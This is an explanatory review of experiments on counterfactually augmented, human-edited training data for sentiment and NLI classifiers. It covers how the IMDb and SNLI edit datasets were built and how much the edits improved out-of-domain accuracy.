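# Human-edited counterfactual training data in language tasks: what the experiments show

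## What is counterfactually augmented data, and why was it expected to help?

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers that pairs labelled texts with edited versions of them. A person changes as little of each text as possible to make a different label correct, and both versions go into the training set. Researchers hoped that classifiers would learn from these pairs what makes a text positive or negative, and stop relying on cues that merely correlate with the label.

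Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. One movie review in their collection complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. An editor made the review positive by changing only "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The first version is called the original (or "seed" in some papers), and the second is called the revised example. Editors had to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. An edit that follows these rules is called a minimal edit.

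*CoBA* (2025) still builds on this idea, but uses a language model to write the altered text. The results of training on human edits have been mixed from early on, and examining the original argument step by step helps explain why.

### How a classifier picks up the wrong cue

To build a sentiment classifier, a developer often starts with a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has learned a good deal about English by predicting missing words in a large body of text. The developer adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a review into a probability for each label, then trains the model on batches of labelled reviews. After each batch, an algorithm measures how far the model's probabilities were from the correct labels and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce that error. This second round of training is called fine-tuning.

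That procedure gives weight to any feature that reduces the error, regardless of what the feature means. When Kaushik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on film reviews, "horror" became one of the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" one of the strongest signs of a positive one, although both words name a genre rather than express an opinion.

"Horror" is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the label in one dataset but does not determine it. A causal feature, such as "awful", helps determine the label, and its relation to the label holds in new domains (papers also call this a "robust" or "core" feature). *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives two informal ways to tell them apart, using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". First, we can easily imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but not one that uses "amazing" as an insult.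 Second, replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it.

Both tests rely on knowledge that the training labels do not contain. In the labeled texts a classifier learns from, "horror" and "awful" are both just words that occur more often in negative reviews. More data of the same sort doesn't help. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model a biased collection process that starts from an even split between labels and, with probability *r*, discards each text that combines a given word with one of the labels. The other label's share among the remaining texts with that word is then 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.75, the share is 80 percent however many texts the collector gathers, and a larger sample only makes the false pattern look more reliable.

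A model that has found "awful" may still give weight to "horror". *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when this happens in a small linear model, where a hidden common cause drives two features but only one of them affects the label. If the model observes the causal feature exactly, least-squares regression gives the other feature a weight of zero. Adding measurement noise to the causal feature shrinks its weight and increases the other's, because the other feature now carries information that the noisy measurement has lost. Review text is not noisy in this sense, but the researchers argue that a network trained on a finite sample captures features such as sarcasm only imperfectly, and that this works much like noise. They call the analysis speculative, which seems fair, since a film review is much more complex than a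 few Gaussian variables.

The line between spurious and causal features is also less clear than the "horror" example suggests. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A film title such as "Titanic" has neither. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because deleting it often flips the label but nobody can predict the label from "not" alone. Papers have called both spurious, although a model should ignore the title and take account of "not". Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even for "amazing", because a competent reader knows that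 the word can appear in a sarcastic negative review. Eisenstein answers that single words will correlate with labels in almost any real text, so someone who knows the task must decide which correlations are dangerous, and in CAD the editor does this.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews and have the same tilt. A classifier that treats "horror" as negative will usually be right on them too. Researchers therefore use an out-of-domain test, meaning data for the same task from another source. Kaushik and colleagues trained on film reviews from the site IMDb and tested on Amazon and Yelp reviews and on Twitter posts. People who review kitchen appliances seldom mention horror, but they also write "excellent" and "awful". CAD could lower accuracy on the IMDb reviews and still work as intended, since it removes a cue that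 is useful there.

### The argument, with counts

Suppose 100 film reviews contain the word "horror", 80 of them negative and 20 positive (the numbers are invented). An editor writes a version of each with the opposite verdict, which adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. Genre has no bearing on the verdict, so the editor has no reason to change "horror", and the word stays in every edited version. In the combined set, it appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews.

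Suppose also that 40 of the negative originals contain "awful". The editor has to remove it to make those reviews positive, and adds it to 10 of the positive originals when making them negative. A third word, "tedious", occurs in 20 negative originals, and the editor happens to leave it in each time.

| Word | Originals (negative / positive) | Revisions (negative / positive) | Combined (negative / positive) | Negative share, before and after |
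|---|---|---|---|---|
| horror | 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 80% → 50% |
| awful | 40 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 100% → 100% |
| tedious | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 100% → 50% |

After the edits, "horror" no longer helps a classifier predict the label. Any weight on it pushes both versions of a text towards the same label, and since their labels differ, this helps on one version as much as it hurts on the other. "Awful" remains as informative as before. Researchers don't have to list suspicious words beforehand, because whatever the editor leaves alone becomes balanced across the labels, including cues that no researcher has thought of.

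The balance depends on including both the originals and the revisions. The revisions alone have the opposite tilt, 20 negative to 80 positive, so a classifier trained only on them would learn to associate horror films with positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, a set of edited IMDb reviews in which every edit flipped the label. Taken alone, the edited reviews had about as many words skewed toward one label as the originals. For edited data that will be used on its own, the researchers advise flipping the label only about half the time.

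The effect also depends on how many originals get a twin. If 800 of 1,000 "horror" reviews are negative and only 100 reviews, with the same 80–20 split, get twins, the combined set has 820 negative and 280 positive reviews. About 75 percent of the reviews containing the word are still negative.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues explain the argument in causal terms in two ways. In the first, features of the text cause the label, and the editor intervenes on the causal feature. In the second, the writer's opinion causes the text, and the editor supplies the review the same person would have written if they had held the opposite opinion and nothing else had changed. In both cases, the intervention breaks the statistical link between the label and the spurious feature.

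### What has to hold

The argument assumes that editors change only causal features. Suppose that in 30 of the 80 negative reviews, the editor also replaces "horror" with "thriller" while making the text positive. "Horror" then appears in 100 negative and 70 positive texts, so some of the original imbalance remains, and "thriller" appears in 30 more positive texts with no matching negative ones. An editor's habits can therefore introduce new cues even when each edit looks reasonable.

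Editors also have to change all the causal features, which is hard because they are told to change as little as possible. An editor can reverse a review's sentiment by rewriting its verdict but leave in a complaint about a tedious middle act. "Tedious" then has the same 50–50 profile in the table as "horror", and a classifier that relies on word counts will treat the two words alike. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. The premise describes two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating. An editor makes the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would have worked too, but a model that learns from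 this pair alone learns to look at the verb and ignore the number. Joshi and He also prove, for a linear model of edits, that such incomplete editing can do worse than no editing. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the effect "myopia".

Finally, the edit must change the text's true label. If an editor softens a negative review without making it positive, and the text enters the training set labeled positive, "horror" still appears equally often under both labels. But the causal features become less reliable, because words that express real complaints now appear under a positive label.

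Of the three requirements, editing every causal feature seems the hardest to meet. Careful checking can catch wrong labels, and editors can follow a rule against needless changes. But a reviewer may express an opinion in a dozen places in a long review, and a minimal edit need not change all of them.

### Edits for testing, and edits that keep the label

People also write minimal edits to test models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the makers of a dataset build a contrast set by slightly changing examples from its test set, usually so that the correct label changes. Experts write the edits without consulting a model, so that the contrast set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. On IMDb, a BERT classifier labelled 93.8 percent of the original test reviews correctly and 84.2 percent of the edited ones, and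 got both members of a pair right in 77.8 percent of cases. People did almost equally well on both versions (94.3 and 93.9 percent), so the edited reviews were not simply harder. A contrast set can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't rule them out, because no set of edits covers everything that could change a label.

A contrast set and a batch of CAD can look identical, but contrast sets are used for testing and CAD for training. A classifier trained on edited reviews will often do better on other edited reviews from the same project, but this gain is not an out-of-domain result, because the editors of both sets followed the same instructions and perhaps had the same habits.

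Other edits leave the correct label unchanged. Adversarial examples, for instance, are texts altered so that a model changes its answer even though the right answer is the same. Some training sets also swap gendered words, such as changing "he" to "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late". The two texts then share a label and differ in the spurious feature, which teaches a model directly that the feature doesn't matter, provided that someone has already identified it. In CAD the two texts differ in the causal feature instead, so nobody has to identify the spurious ones, but people have to make the edits. A program can swap pronouns from a list, but as Gardner and colleagues point out, a program that could reliably change a text's correct label would in most cases already have to be able to do the task.

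### Compared with what?

Whether CAD helps depends on the training data it is compared with. An additive comparison compares the originals plus their revisions with the originals alone, so the CAD set is also larger. A size-matched comparison compares the CAD set with an equal number of ordinary, unedited examples.

The additive and size-matched comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,700 original reviews, it classified 87.4 percent of ordinary IMDb test reviews correctly. Adding the 1,700 revisions raised accuracy to 88.5 percent, an additive gain of 1.1 points. Training on 3,400 unedited reviews instead gave 90.2 percent, so the size-matched comparison shows a loss of 1.7 points. The test reviews came from the same domain as the training data, where CAD removes a useful cue, so these results don't show whether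 the method achieves its main purpose.

The split also appears out of domain. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained a model on 8,300 original and revised NLI examples and tested it on NLI examples from other sources. It beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone but did no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, found much the same with yes/no questions. Each further edit helped when the number of originals was fixed, but edited questions were on the whole about as useful as new ones when the total number of questions was fixed.

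An additive gain can't show that flipping labels caused the improvement, since more text of almost any kind tends to help. The size-matched comparison rules out that explanation, but it compares edited texts, which mostly repeat their originals, with fresh ones that bring in new topics and vocabulary. In the data of Huang and colleagues, the CAD set had about 70 percent as many distinct four-word sequences as the unedited set of equal size. Someone working in a language with few available texts may only be able to edit existing ones, in which case the additive figure is the relevant one. Someone who can commission new examples needs the size-matched figure, and also needs to know how much an edit costs compared with a new text.

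## How were the human-edited datasets made?

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton built two edited datasets, one from film reviews and one from NLI sentence pairs. They recruited editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers had to live in the United States, have completed at least 500 tasks on the site, and have had more than 97 percent of their work approved. 713 people took part, and 518 of them wrote edits that are in the final data. The rest presumably include people who only checked labels.

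Each editor saw a text, its current label and a new label, and had to make "a small number of changes". The instructions required the edited text to fit the new label and stay coherent, with no unnecessary changes. They didn't ask editors to find everything that supported the old label, so a revision that left a few complaints in place could arguably still follow the instructions.

### Film reviews

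The reviews came from the standard IMDb sentiment dataset of 50,000 reviews. To keep the editing manageable, the researchers dropped the longest fifth. They then drew 2,500 at random from the training half of the rest, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Two workers edited each review.

Kaushik and colleagues then spent four weeks reading every revision. They rejected the roughly 2 percent that were spam or still had the old sentiment. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision, which reduced the set to 2,440. For each remaining review, they kept one revision, chosen at random.

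If all sixty of those reviews had received two revisions, they would account for 120 rejections, or 2.4 percent of 5,000, which is roughly the whole rejection rate. So most of the rejected revisions seem to have come in pairs from the same review, which suggests that the problem was a few hard-to-reverse reviews more than a few careless workers.

### Sentence pairs

For NLI, the researchers again sampled 2,500 examples with balanced labels, this time from SNLI, which has about 500,000 training pairs. NLI has three labels, so each pair's label could change to either of two others. In one task, workers rewrote the hypothesis once for each new label and left the premise alone. In another, they rewrote the premise once for each new label and left the hypothesis alone, which brought the total to four revisions per pair.

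The table below illustrates such a set. The original and the two new hypotheses come from the dataset, but the two new premises are made up to complete the example.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
| New hypothesis | (unchanged) | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
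| New hypothesis | (unchanged) | The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |
| New premise | An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | (unchanged) | Entailment |
| New premise | An older man raises his eyebrows in surprise. | (unchanged) | Neutral |

Editing the premise as well as the hypothesis addresses a known weakness of SNLI, which is that a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. This is possible because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that differed by label. Gardner and colleagues, in their work on contrast sets, cite the finding that "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples but often appear in its contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on only the hypotheses from all 500,000 pairs. It labelled 69.0 percent of the ordinary test pairs correctly, compared with 34.7 percent for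 always choosing the most common label.

New hypotheses alone would not fix this, because each comes with its own label and could contain its own giveaway words. New premises help more. In the table, "The man has no glasses" appears three times, once with each label, so a model that reads only that sentence cannot tell which label is correct. When the researchers trained the same network on the hypotheses from about 8,300 original and revised pairs, its accuracy on ordinary test pairs was 44.0 percent, compared with 60.2 percent after training on the same number of unedited pairs. The network trained on all 500,000 pairs was only 15.4 percent accurate on test pairs with new premises. This is well below chance because the label it had learned to expect from each hypothesis was usually the original one, which the editors had made wrong by changing the premise.

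For each sentence pair, three workers from a separate group judged whether the label was right. If all three agreed, the researchers followed their decision. Otherwise, the researchers looked at the pair themselves. An original stayed in the dataset only if all four of its revisions were valid, and this rule removed about 9 percent of the data.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 2 percent for reviews, because one bad revision was enough to discard a whole set of five. The share of bad revisions was a little over 2 percent if each discarded set contained only one, and 9 percent if all four revisions in each discarded set were bad. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

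The final sizes were as follows. The totals match those in *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on training with edited pairs.

| Split | IMDb originals | IMDb revisions | SNLI originals | SNLI revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,707 | 1,707 | 1,666 | 6,664 |
| Validation | 245 | 245 | 200 | 800 |
| Test | 488 | 488 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | 2,440 | 2,440 | 2,266 | 9,064 |

These datasets are small. The NLI set is also less varied than it looks, because its 8,330 training examples consist of 1,666 original SNLI pairs and four revisions of each.

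Both rounds of checking focused mainly on the label. Kaushik and colleagues describe no systematic check for needless changes or for leftover phrases that still supported the old label. The low rejection rates are therefore good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but weak evidence that the edits were minimal or complete.

### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues read the revised reviews and found eight common kinds of edit. The simplest were replacing a modifier ("fascinating" became "expected"), inserting a modifier, inserting a whole phrase, and changing the star rating. Less direct edits weakened praise with a qualifier, so that a film became "only slightly more intriguing", or presented a fact as a disappointed hope, so that a fantastic world was now "supposed to be fantastic". Some editors reframed a judgement, turning "not all of the story makes full sense" into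 "some of the story makes sense". Others made praise sarcastic. Where one reviewer had credited a film with a "deep and realistic view", the editor put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)".

The sarcasm example shows how hard an edited review can be to classify. The negative version still contains "deep" and "realistic", so a model that counts words has to learn from the punctuation and the aside that the reviewer doesn't mean them.

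The ten words that editors removed most often and the ten they inserted most often show a difference between the two directions. The table separates words that clearly express an opinion from the rest:

| Direction | Removed: opinion words | Removed: other words | Inserted: opinion words | Inserted: other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | good, great, love | film, movie, story, like, really, see, would | bad | film, movie, story, even, like, one, really, see, would |
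| Negative to positive | bad, waste, worst | even, like, little, much, never, nothing, would | amazing, best, better, good, great, well | even, many, much, watch |

Editors mostly added plain praise to make reviews positive. When they made reviews negative, "bad" was the only clearly negative word among the ten they added most. Seven of the ten were common words such as "movie" and "really" that also appear in the list of removed words, probably because editors rewrote the phrases around them. Perhaps editors had more ways of making a review negative than positive, including sarcasm and faint praise, so no single word dominated. The lists give only raw frequencies, so they can't confirm this explanation.

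In the sentence pairs, editors changed what people were doing, swapped one person or place for another, added details, altered numbers, and added or removed negations. For example, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts a premise about a lecture hall. To make a hypothesis neutral, an editor could add something the premise doesn't settle, such as by changing "another woman" to "a family member". When editing premises, they more often added or removed evidence. Removing "in her left pocket" from a sentence about a girl with a tennis ball leaves open whether the ball is in her pocket.

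Some of these edits require the reader to infer a fair amount. For example, the hypothesis "He is fishing" was neutral when the premise described a man standing on a river bank. An editor turned it into a contradiction by giving the man "only a camera", so the reader has to infer that he has no fishing rod.

The words that editors most often removed or inserted are less revealing here than in the reviews. Most name people, colours, clothes or everyday actions, and many appear in both the removed and inserted lists. One exception is "no", which is among the ten words editors most often inserted when rewriting a hypothesis to make it a contradiction, and is on none of the lists for other labels.

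Joshi and He later used automatic rules to sort the SNLI training edits by grammatical form. In the largest category, about 40 percent of the examples, the edit replaces a short phrase and leaves the rest of the sentence's structure unchanged. Another 23 percent swap a few words for others of the same part of speech, and 21 percent only insert words. Edits that only delete words make up 8 percent, changes to number words 5 percent, and changes to negation 3 percent. The training data therefore contains many replaced phrases and rather few changed numbers, although either can decide whether a hypothesis follows.

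One way to test whether the editors changed the right words is to delete the passages they edited from the original reviews and train on what remains. When Kaushik and colleagues did this, a linear classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 80.0 to 57.8 percent, and BERT's fell from 87.4 to 49.2 percent, which is no better than guessing. The edited passages therefore contained most of what the models had been using. The linear classifier still did somewhat better than chance, so the unedited text also held some clues to the label. These may have been spurious clues, such as genre, or opinions that the editors had left unchanged.

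A follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues comes closer to separating those two explanations. They replaced words in the training reviews with random ones, either in the edited passages or everywhere else, and tested a linear classifier on IMDb and Yelp. On IMDb, replacing either set of words lowered accuracy by 10 or 11 points. On Yelp, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, while replacing the others raised it by 1.5 points. This is what one would expect if editors mostly changed words whose meaning carries over to other kinds of reviews, and mostly left alone words that only help with films. The difference was smaller for BERT, whose Yelp accuracy fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and by 13.6 points when the others were.

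### How far two editors agreed

Two workers had edited each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could check whether both workers had changed the same places. They marked every position in the original where an editor had replaced or inserted something, then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of marks, which is the number of positions both editors changed divided by the number at least one changed. If two editors each change ten places and have four in common, they have changed sixteen different places, and the similarity is 4/16, or 25 percent.

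The average across all reviews was 25.5 percent, so the typical overlap was about as large as in that example. It fell steadily as reviews got longer:

| Review length (tokens, roughly words) | Agreement on where to edit |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 41.6% |
| 51–100 | 32.7% |
| 101–150 | 26.3% |
| 151–200 | 23.4% |
| 201–250 | 21.6% |
| 251–300 | 20.3% |
| 301–329 | 16.2% |

The researchers had already removed the longest fifth of the reviews, and agreement on those would probably have been lower still.

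Agreement was lower for replacements alone (19.3 percent) and insertions alone (14.3 percent), apparently because one editor sometimes replaced a word where the other inserted one. The measure ignores what the editors wrote. If one editor replaces "worst" with "best" and the other replaces it with "wildest", they count as agreeing, so the percentages understate how much the revisions differed.

If every editor had changed all the causal features of a review and nothing else, the two sets of replacements should have been nearly identical, but they were very different. Careless editing may explain part of this, since nobody screened systematically for needless changes. But agreement also fell as reviews got longer, perhaps because a longer review expresses its opinion in more places and so offers more ways to reverse it. One editor might rewrite the opening verdict and the star rating, while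 another leaves the opening alone and makes the praise in the middle sarcastic. Both revisions can pass the label check, even though each keeps some wording that the other editor thought had to change.

Gardner and colleagues had three experts edit the 488 test reviews again for their contrast set, and the choice of editor seems to have mattered there too. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT classifier, trained on 19,000 original reviews, scored 93.2 percent on the original test reviews and 88.3 percent on the crowd workers' revisions, a drop of 4.9 points. Gardner and colleagues' BERT classifier had almost the same accuracy on the original test reviews but dropped 9.6 points on the experts' revisions. The two classifiers were trained separately, so the difference is only suggestive.

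There are usually several ways to edit a text to change its label, and each revision shows one of them. The researchers had two revisions of most reviews but randomly chose only one for the final dataset. A classifier trained on that dataset therefore learns from only one person's way of reversing each review.

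## Did human edits make sentiment classifiers generalise better?

Kaushik and colleagues tried their edited film reviews on five kinds of classifier. A support vector machine (SVM) and a Naive Bayes classifier used the words in a review but ignored their order. A Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions, started with random word representations and learned everything from the training reviews. BERT was pretrained, and so was ELMo, the older language model that supplied word representations for the fifth classifier, an LSTM.

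### Scores on original and revised reviews

The researchers trained each classifier on several sets of reviews, then tested it on the 488 original test reviews and on the revised versions of those reviews. Each cell below gives the percentage correct on originals, then on revisions:

| Trained on | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 81.9 / 66.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
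| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and the revisions | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

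An SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones. A revised review keeps most of its old words, including some that were merely correlated with the old label, and these still push the classifier towards that label. BERT's accuracy was only about 5 points lower on revisions than on originals. The researchers suggest this may be because it was pretrained on a great deal of text in which the patterns of film reviews don't hold. Enlarging Naive Bayes's training set to 19,000 original reviews lowered its accuracy on revisions from 47.3 to 42.8 percent.

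Training on both original and revised reviews raised every classifier's accuracy on revised reviews to at least 87 percent. On ordinary reviews, the SVM lost 1.4 points and BERT lost 1.7 compared with training on the same number of originals, while the other three classifiers gained between 1.1 and 3.7. BERT's loss amounts to about eight of the 488 test reviews, so it's hard to say whether training on both versions made it any worse.

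The SVM's weights are easy to read, so they also show the mechanism. When it learned from originals alone or revisions alone, it relied on words such as "horror", "romantic", "will", "jesus" and "script". These words stopped being predictive when it learned from both. The researchers say this is because editors never touch such words. That isn't quite right, since their list also includes "even", one of the words that editors most often removed and inserted, but the explanation seems to fit "horror".

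These results don't show that the classifiers became better at judging sentiment in general. Kaushik and colleagues divided the reviews into training and test sets after collecting the revisions, so the same pool of workers wrote the revisions in both sets. A classifier could therefore do well by learning those workers' writing habits.

The revisions seem to have had a recognisable style. The SVM reached 91.2 percent accuracy on revisions after training on 1,707 of them, but only 80.0 percent on originals after training on the same number of originals. The edited reviews were therefore easier for a model that counts words, probably because editors kept using the same ones, such as "great" and "amazing". When the researchers trained BERT to tell originals from revisions, it was right 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They ran this check because a model that recognises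 revisions could learn separate rules for the two kinds of text. It might treat "horror" as a bad sign in an original and a good sign in a revision, and so keep the association that the revisions were meant to remove.

*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019), which also trains a model to separate original reviews from revised ones, argues that re-annotated reviews are generally a less informative test than data from another real domain. This objection is also practical for sentiment, since many natural datasets exist.

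### Tests on other kinds of text

Kaushik and colleagues did run such tests. They used Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, beauty items and software, Yelp reviews, and Twitter posts. The comparison was size-matched, with 3,400 originals on one side and the 1,707 originals plus their revisions on the other. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on originals only, then after training on CAD:

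| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Classifiers trained on CAD did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, and ELMo's gain on Twitter was only half a point. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points on the three test sets but lost 1.7 points on film reviews in the same size-matched comparison. This is what one would expect if the edits had removed a cue that helps only with films, and it's the study's best evidence that the method works as intended.

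The size of the gains is less certain. The researchers report one accuracy per cell and don't say how much it varies between random seeds. Fine-tuning starts with a randomly initialised output layer and goes through the training examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can differ by a point or more. A gain of 16 points would remain despite this variation, but a gain of 3 or 4 might shrink or grow considerably.

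The test sets also contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier can appear to improve just by predicting the more common label more often. For example, on a set of 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, a classifier that gets 70 percent of the positive reviews and 90 percent of the negative ones right has an accuracy of 74 percent. A classifier with those two rates reversed has an accuracy of 86 percent, although both would score 80 percent on a balanced set.

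### The same group's second test

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues balanced the test sets and repeated the size-matched comparison with four of the classifiers. The table gives the gain from CAD in points, first in the original study and then in the repeat:

| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 2.4, then 4.8 | 5.3, then 3.7 | 5.8, then 3.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.7, then 4.3 | 9.3, then 8.7 | 12.1, then 4.0 |
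| Bi-LSTM | 16.8, then 2.5 | 13.4, then 7.5 | 8.2, then 1.7 |
| BERT | 5.1, then 3.3 | 3.6, then 10.2 | 4.1, then 2.3 |

All twelve gains are positive, but most are smaller than before, and none is as large as the largest earlier ones. On Amazon, the accuracy of Naive Bayes rose from 66.9 to 74.3 percent when trained on originals and fell from 82.6 to 78.6 percent when trained on CAD. Balancing would have this effect if the classifier had favoured the rarer label after training on originals and the more common one after training on CAD. Much of the earlier 15.7-point gain therefore probably came from a change in which label the classifier favoured. The Bi-LSTM results are harder to interpret because the researchers also enlarged the network and added an attention layer.

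BERT's gain on Twitter instead nearly tripled, from 3.6 to 10.2 points. The CAD model's score hardly changed (82.9 percent, then 82.8), but the score of the model trained on originals fell from 79.3 to 72.6. An appendix to the same paper suggests that 72.6 is unusually low. It gives results for BERT trained on only the 1,707 originals, and more results from the experiments with randomly replaced words. In one version, an automatic method identified the words that most influenced a model's predictions, and the researchers randomly replaced a tenth of them.

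| BERT trained on | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| 1,707 originals and their revisions | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| 1,707 originals, a tenth of the influential words scrambled | 82.4 | 82.6 | 88.3 |

Doubling the number of originals apparently made BERT almost 4 points worse on Twitter. There is no obvious reason for this, so it is more likely an unlucky training run than a real effect. In an additive comparison, against the smaller set of originals, CAD's gain on Twitter is 6.4 points instead of 10.2.

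The last row of the table is more troubling for CAD. BERT did about as well after training on half as many reviews, with no human edits and some random words added. That row shows the most favourable of six ways of scrambling a tenth of the selected words. The other five did less well on Amazon, so the result doesn't show that noise is as good as editing. But five of the six (all except scrambling the words that human editors had changed) also raised BERT's accuracy on the revised film reviews from 82.2 percent to between 91 and 93 percent, without any revised reviews in training. Perhaps a little noise keeps BERT from memorising a small training set, or perhaps the models trained on clean originals were poor runs. In either case, some of the apparent benefit of human edits may be due to a weak baseline.

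In a useful control, the researchers had four automatic style-transfer systems, published between 2017 and 2020, rewrite the same originals with the opposite sentiment, and trained classifiers on the results. Human edits gave higher accuracy than all four systems, for every classifier and every test set. With BERT, the lead over the best system was 4.9 points on Amazon, 3.5 on Twitter and 1.9 on Yelp. So training on rewritten text with flipped labels wasn't enough by itself, at least when the rewriting was as clumsy as these systems' was.

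### Adding the edits to a larger training set

In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) added the human edits to a much larger set of original reviews. The paper is mainly about a system that writes edits automatically, and the human edits served as a comparison. They compared a classifier trained on 22,500 original IMDb reviews with one trained on the same reviews plus the human revisions. Adding the revisions made the training set about 8 percent larger, which is too small an increase for size alone to matter much.

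Their classifier was a "rationalizer" built from T5-small, a small pretrained language model. It first selects a subset of the words in a review, then predicts the label from those words only. They trained it with five random seeds, so each result has a mean and a standard deviation:

| Test set | Originals only | With human edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IMDb reviews | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | −0.2 |
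| IMDb, edited by crowd workers | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 92.9 ± 0.9 | +1.5 |
| IMDb, edited by experts (contrast set) | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 90.4 ± 1.6 | +1.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 76.5 ± 1.6 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | +0.1 |
| SST-2 | 79.8 ± 1.6 | 80.7 ± 1.3 | +0.9 |
| Amazon | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 86.3 ± 1.0 | +0.3 |
| Yelp | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | +0.6 |

The four out-of-domain gains average about half a point, and all are smaller than the variation between runs. On Yelp, for example, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.6 points, as large as the difference itself. Since all four are gains, the edits may have helped slightly, but the results are also compatible with no effect.

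The gains on edited reviews are larger and clearer. Gardner and colleagues' experts edited some of these reviews, while crowd workers wrote the revisions in the training set, so the classifier can't have improved on the expert edits just by learning the crowd workers' habits. It seems to have become more sensitive to small changes that reverse a review's meaning, but this did little for its accuracy on ordinary text from other sources.

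Several things could explain why the out-of-domain gain was so much smaller than in the earlier studies. Only about 1,700 of the 22,500 originals had an edited twin, so most of the original imbalance in words like "horror" would have remained. There may also have been less to fix, since a classifier trained on 22,500 reviews learns words like "awful" and "excellent" better than one trained on 3,400. Finally, Treviso and colleagues weighted the counterfactual examples in training, and chose a weight of 0.01 for IMDb because it gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews. If they applied that weight to the human edits too, the edits could have had little effect.

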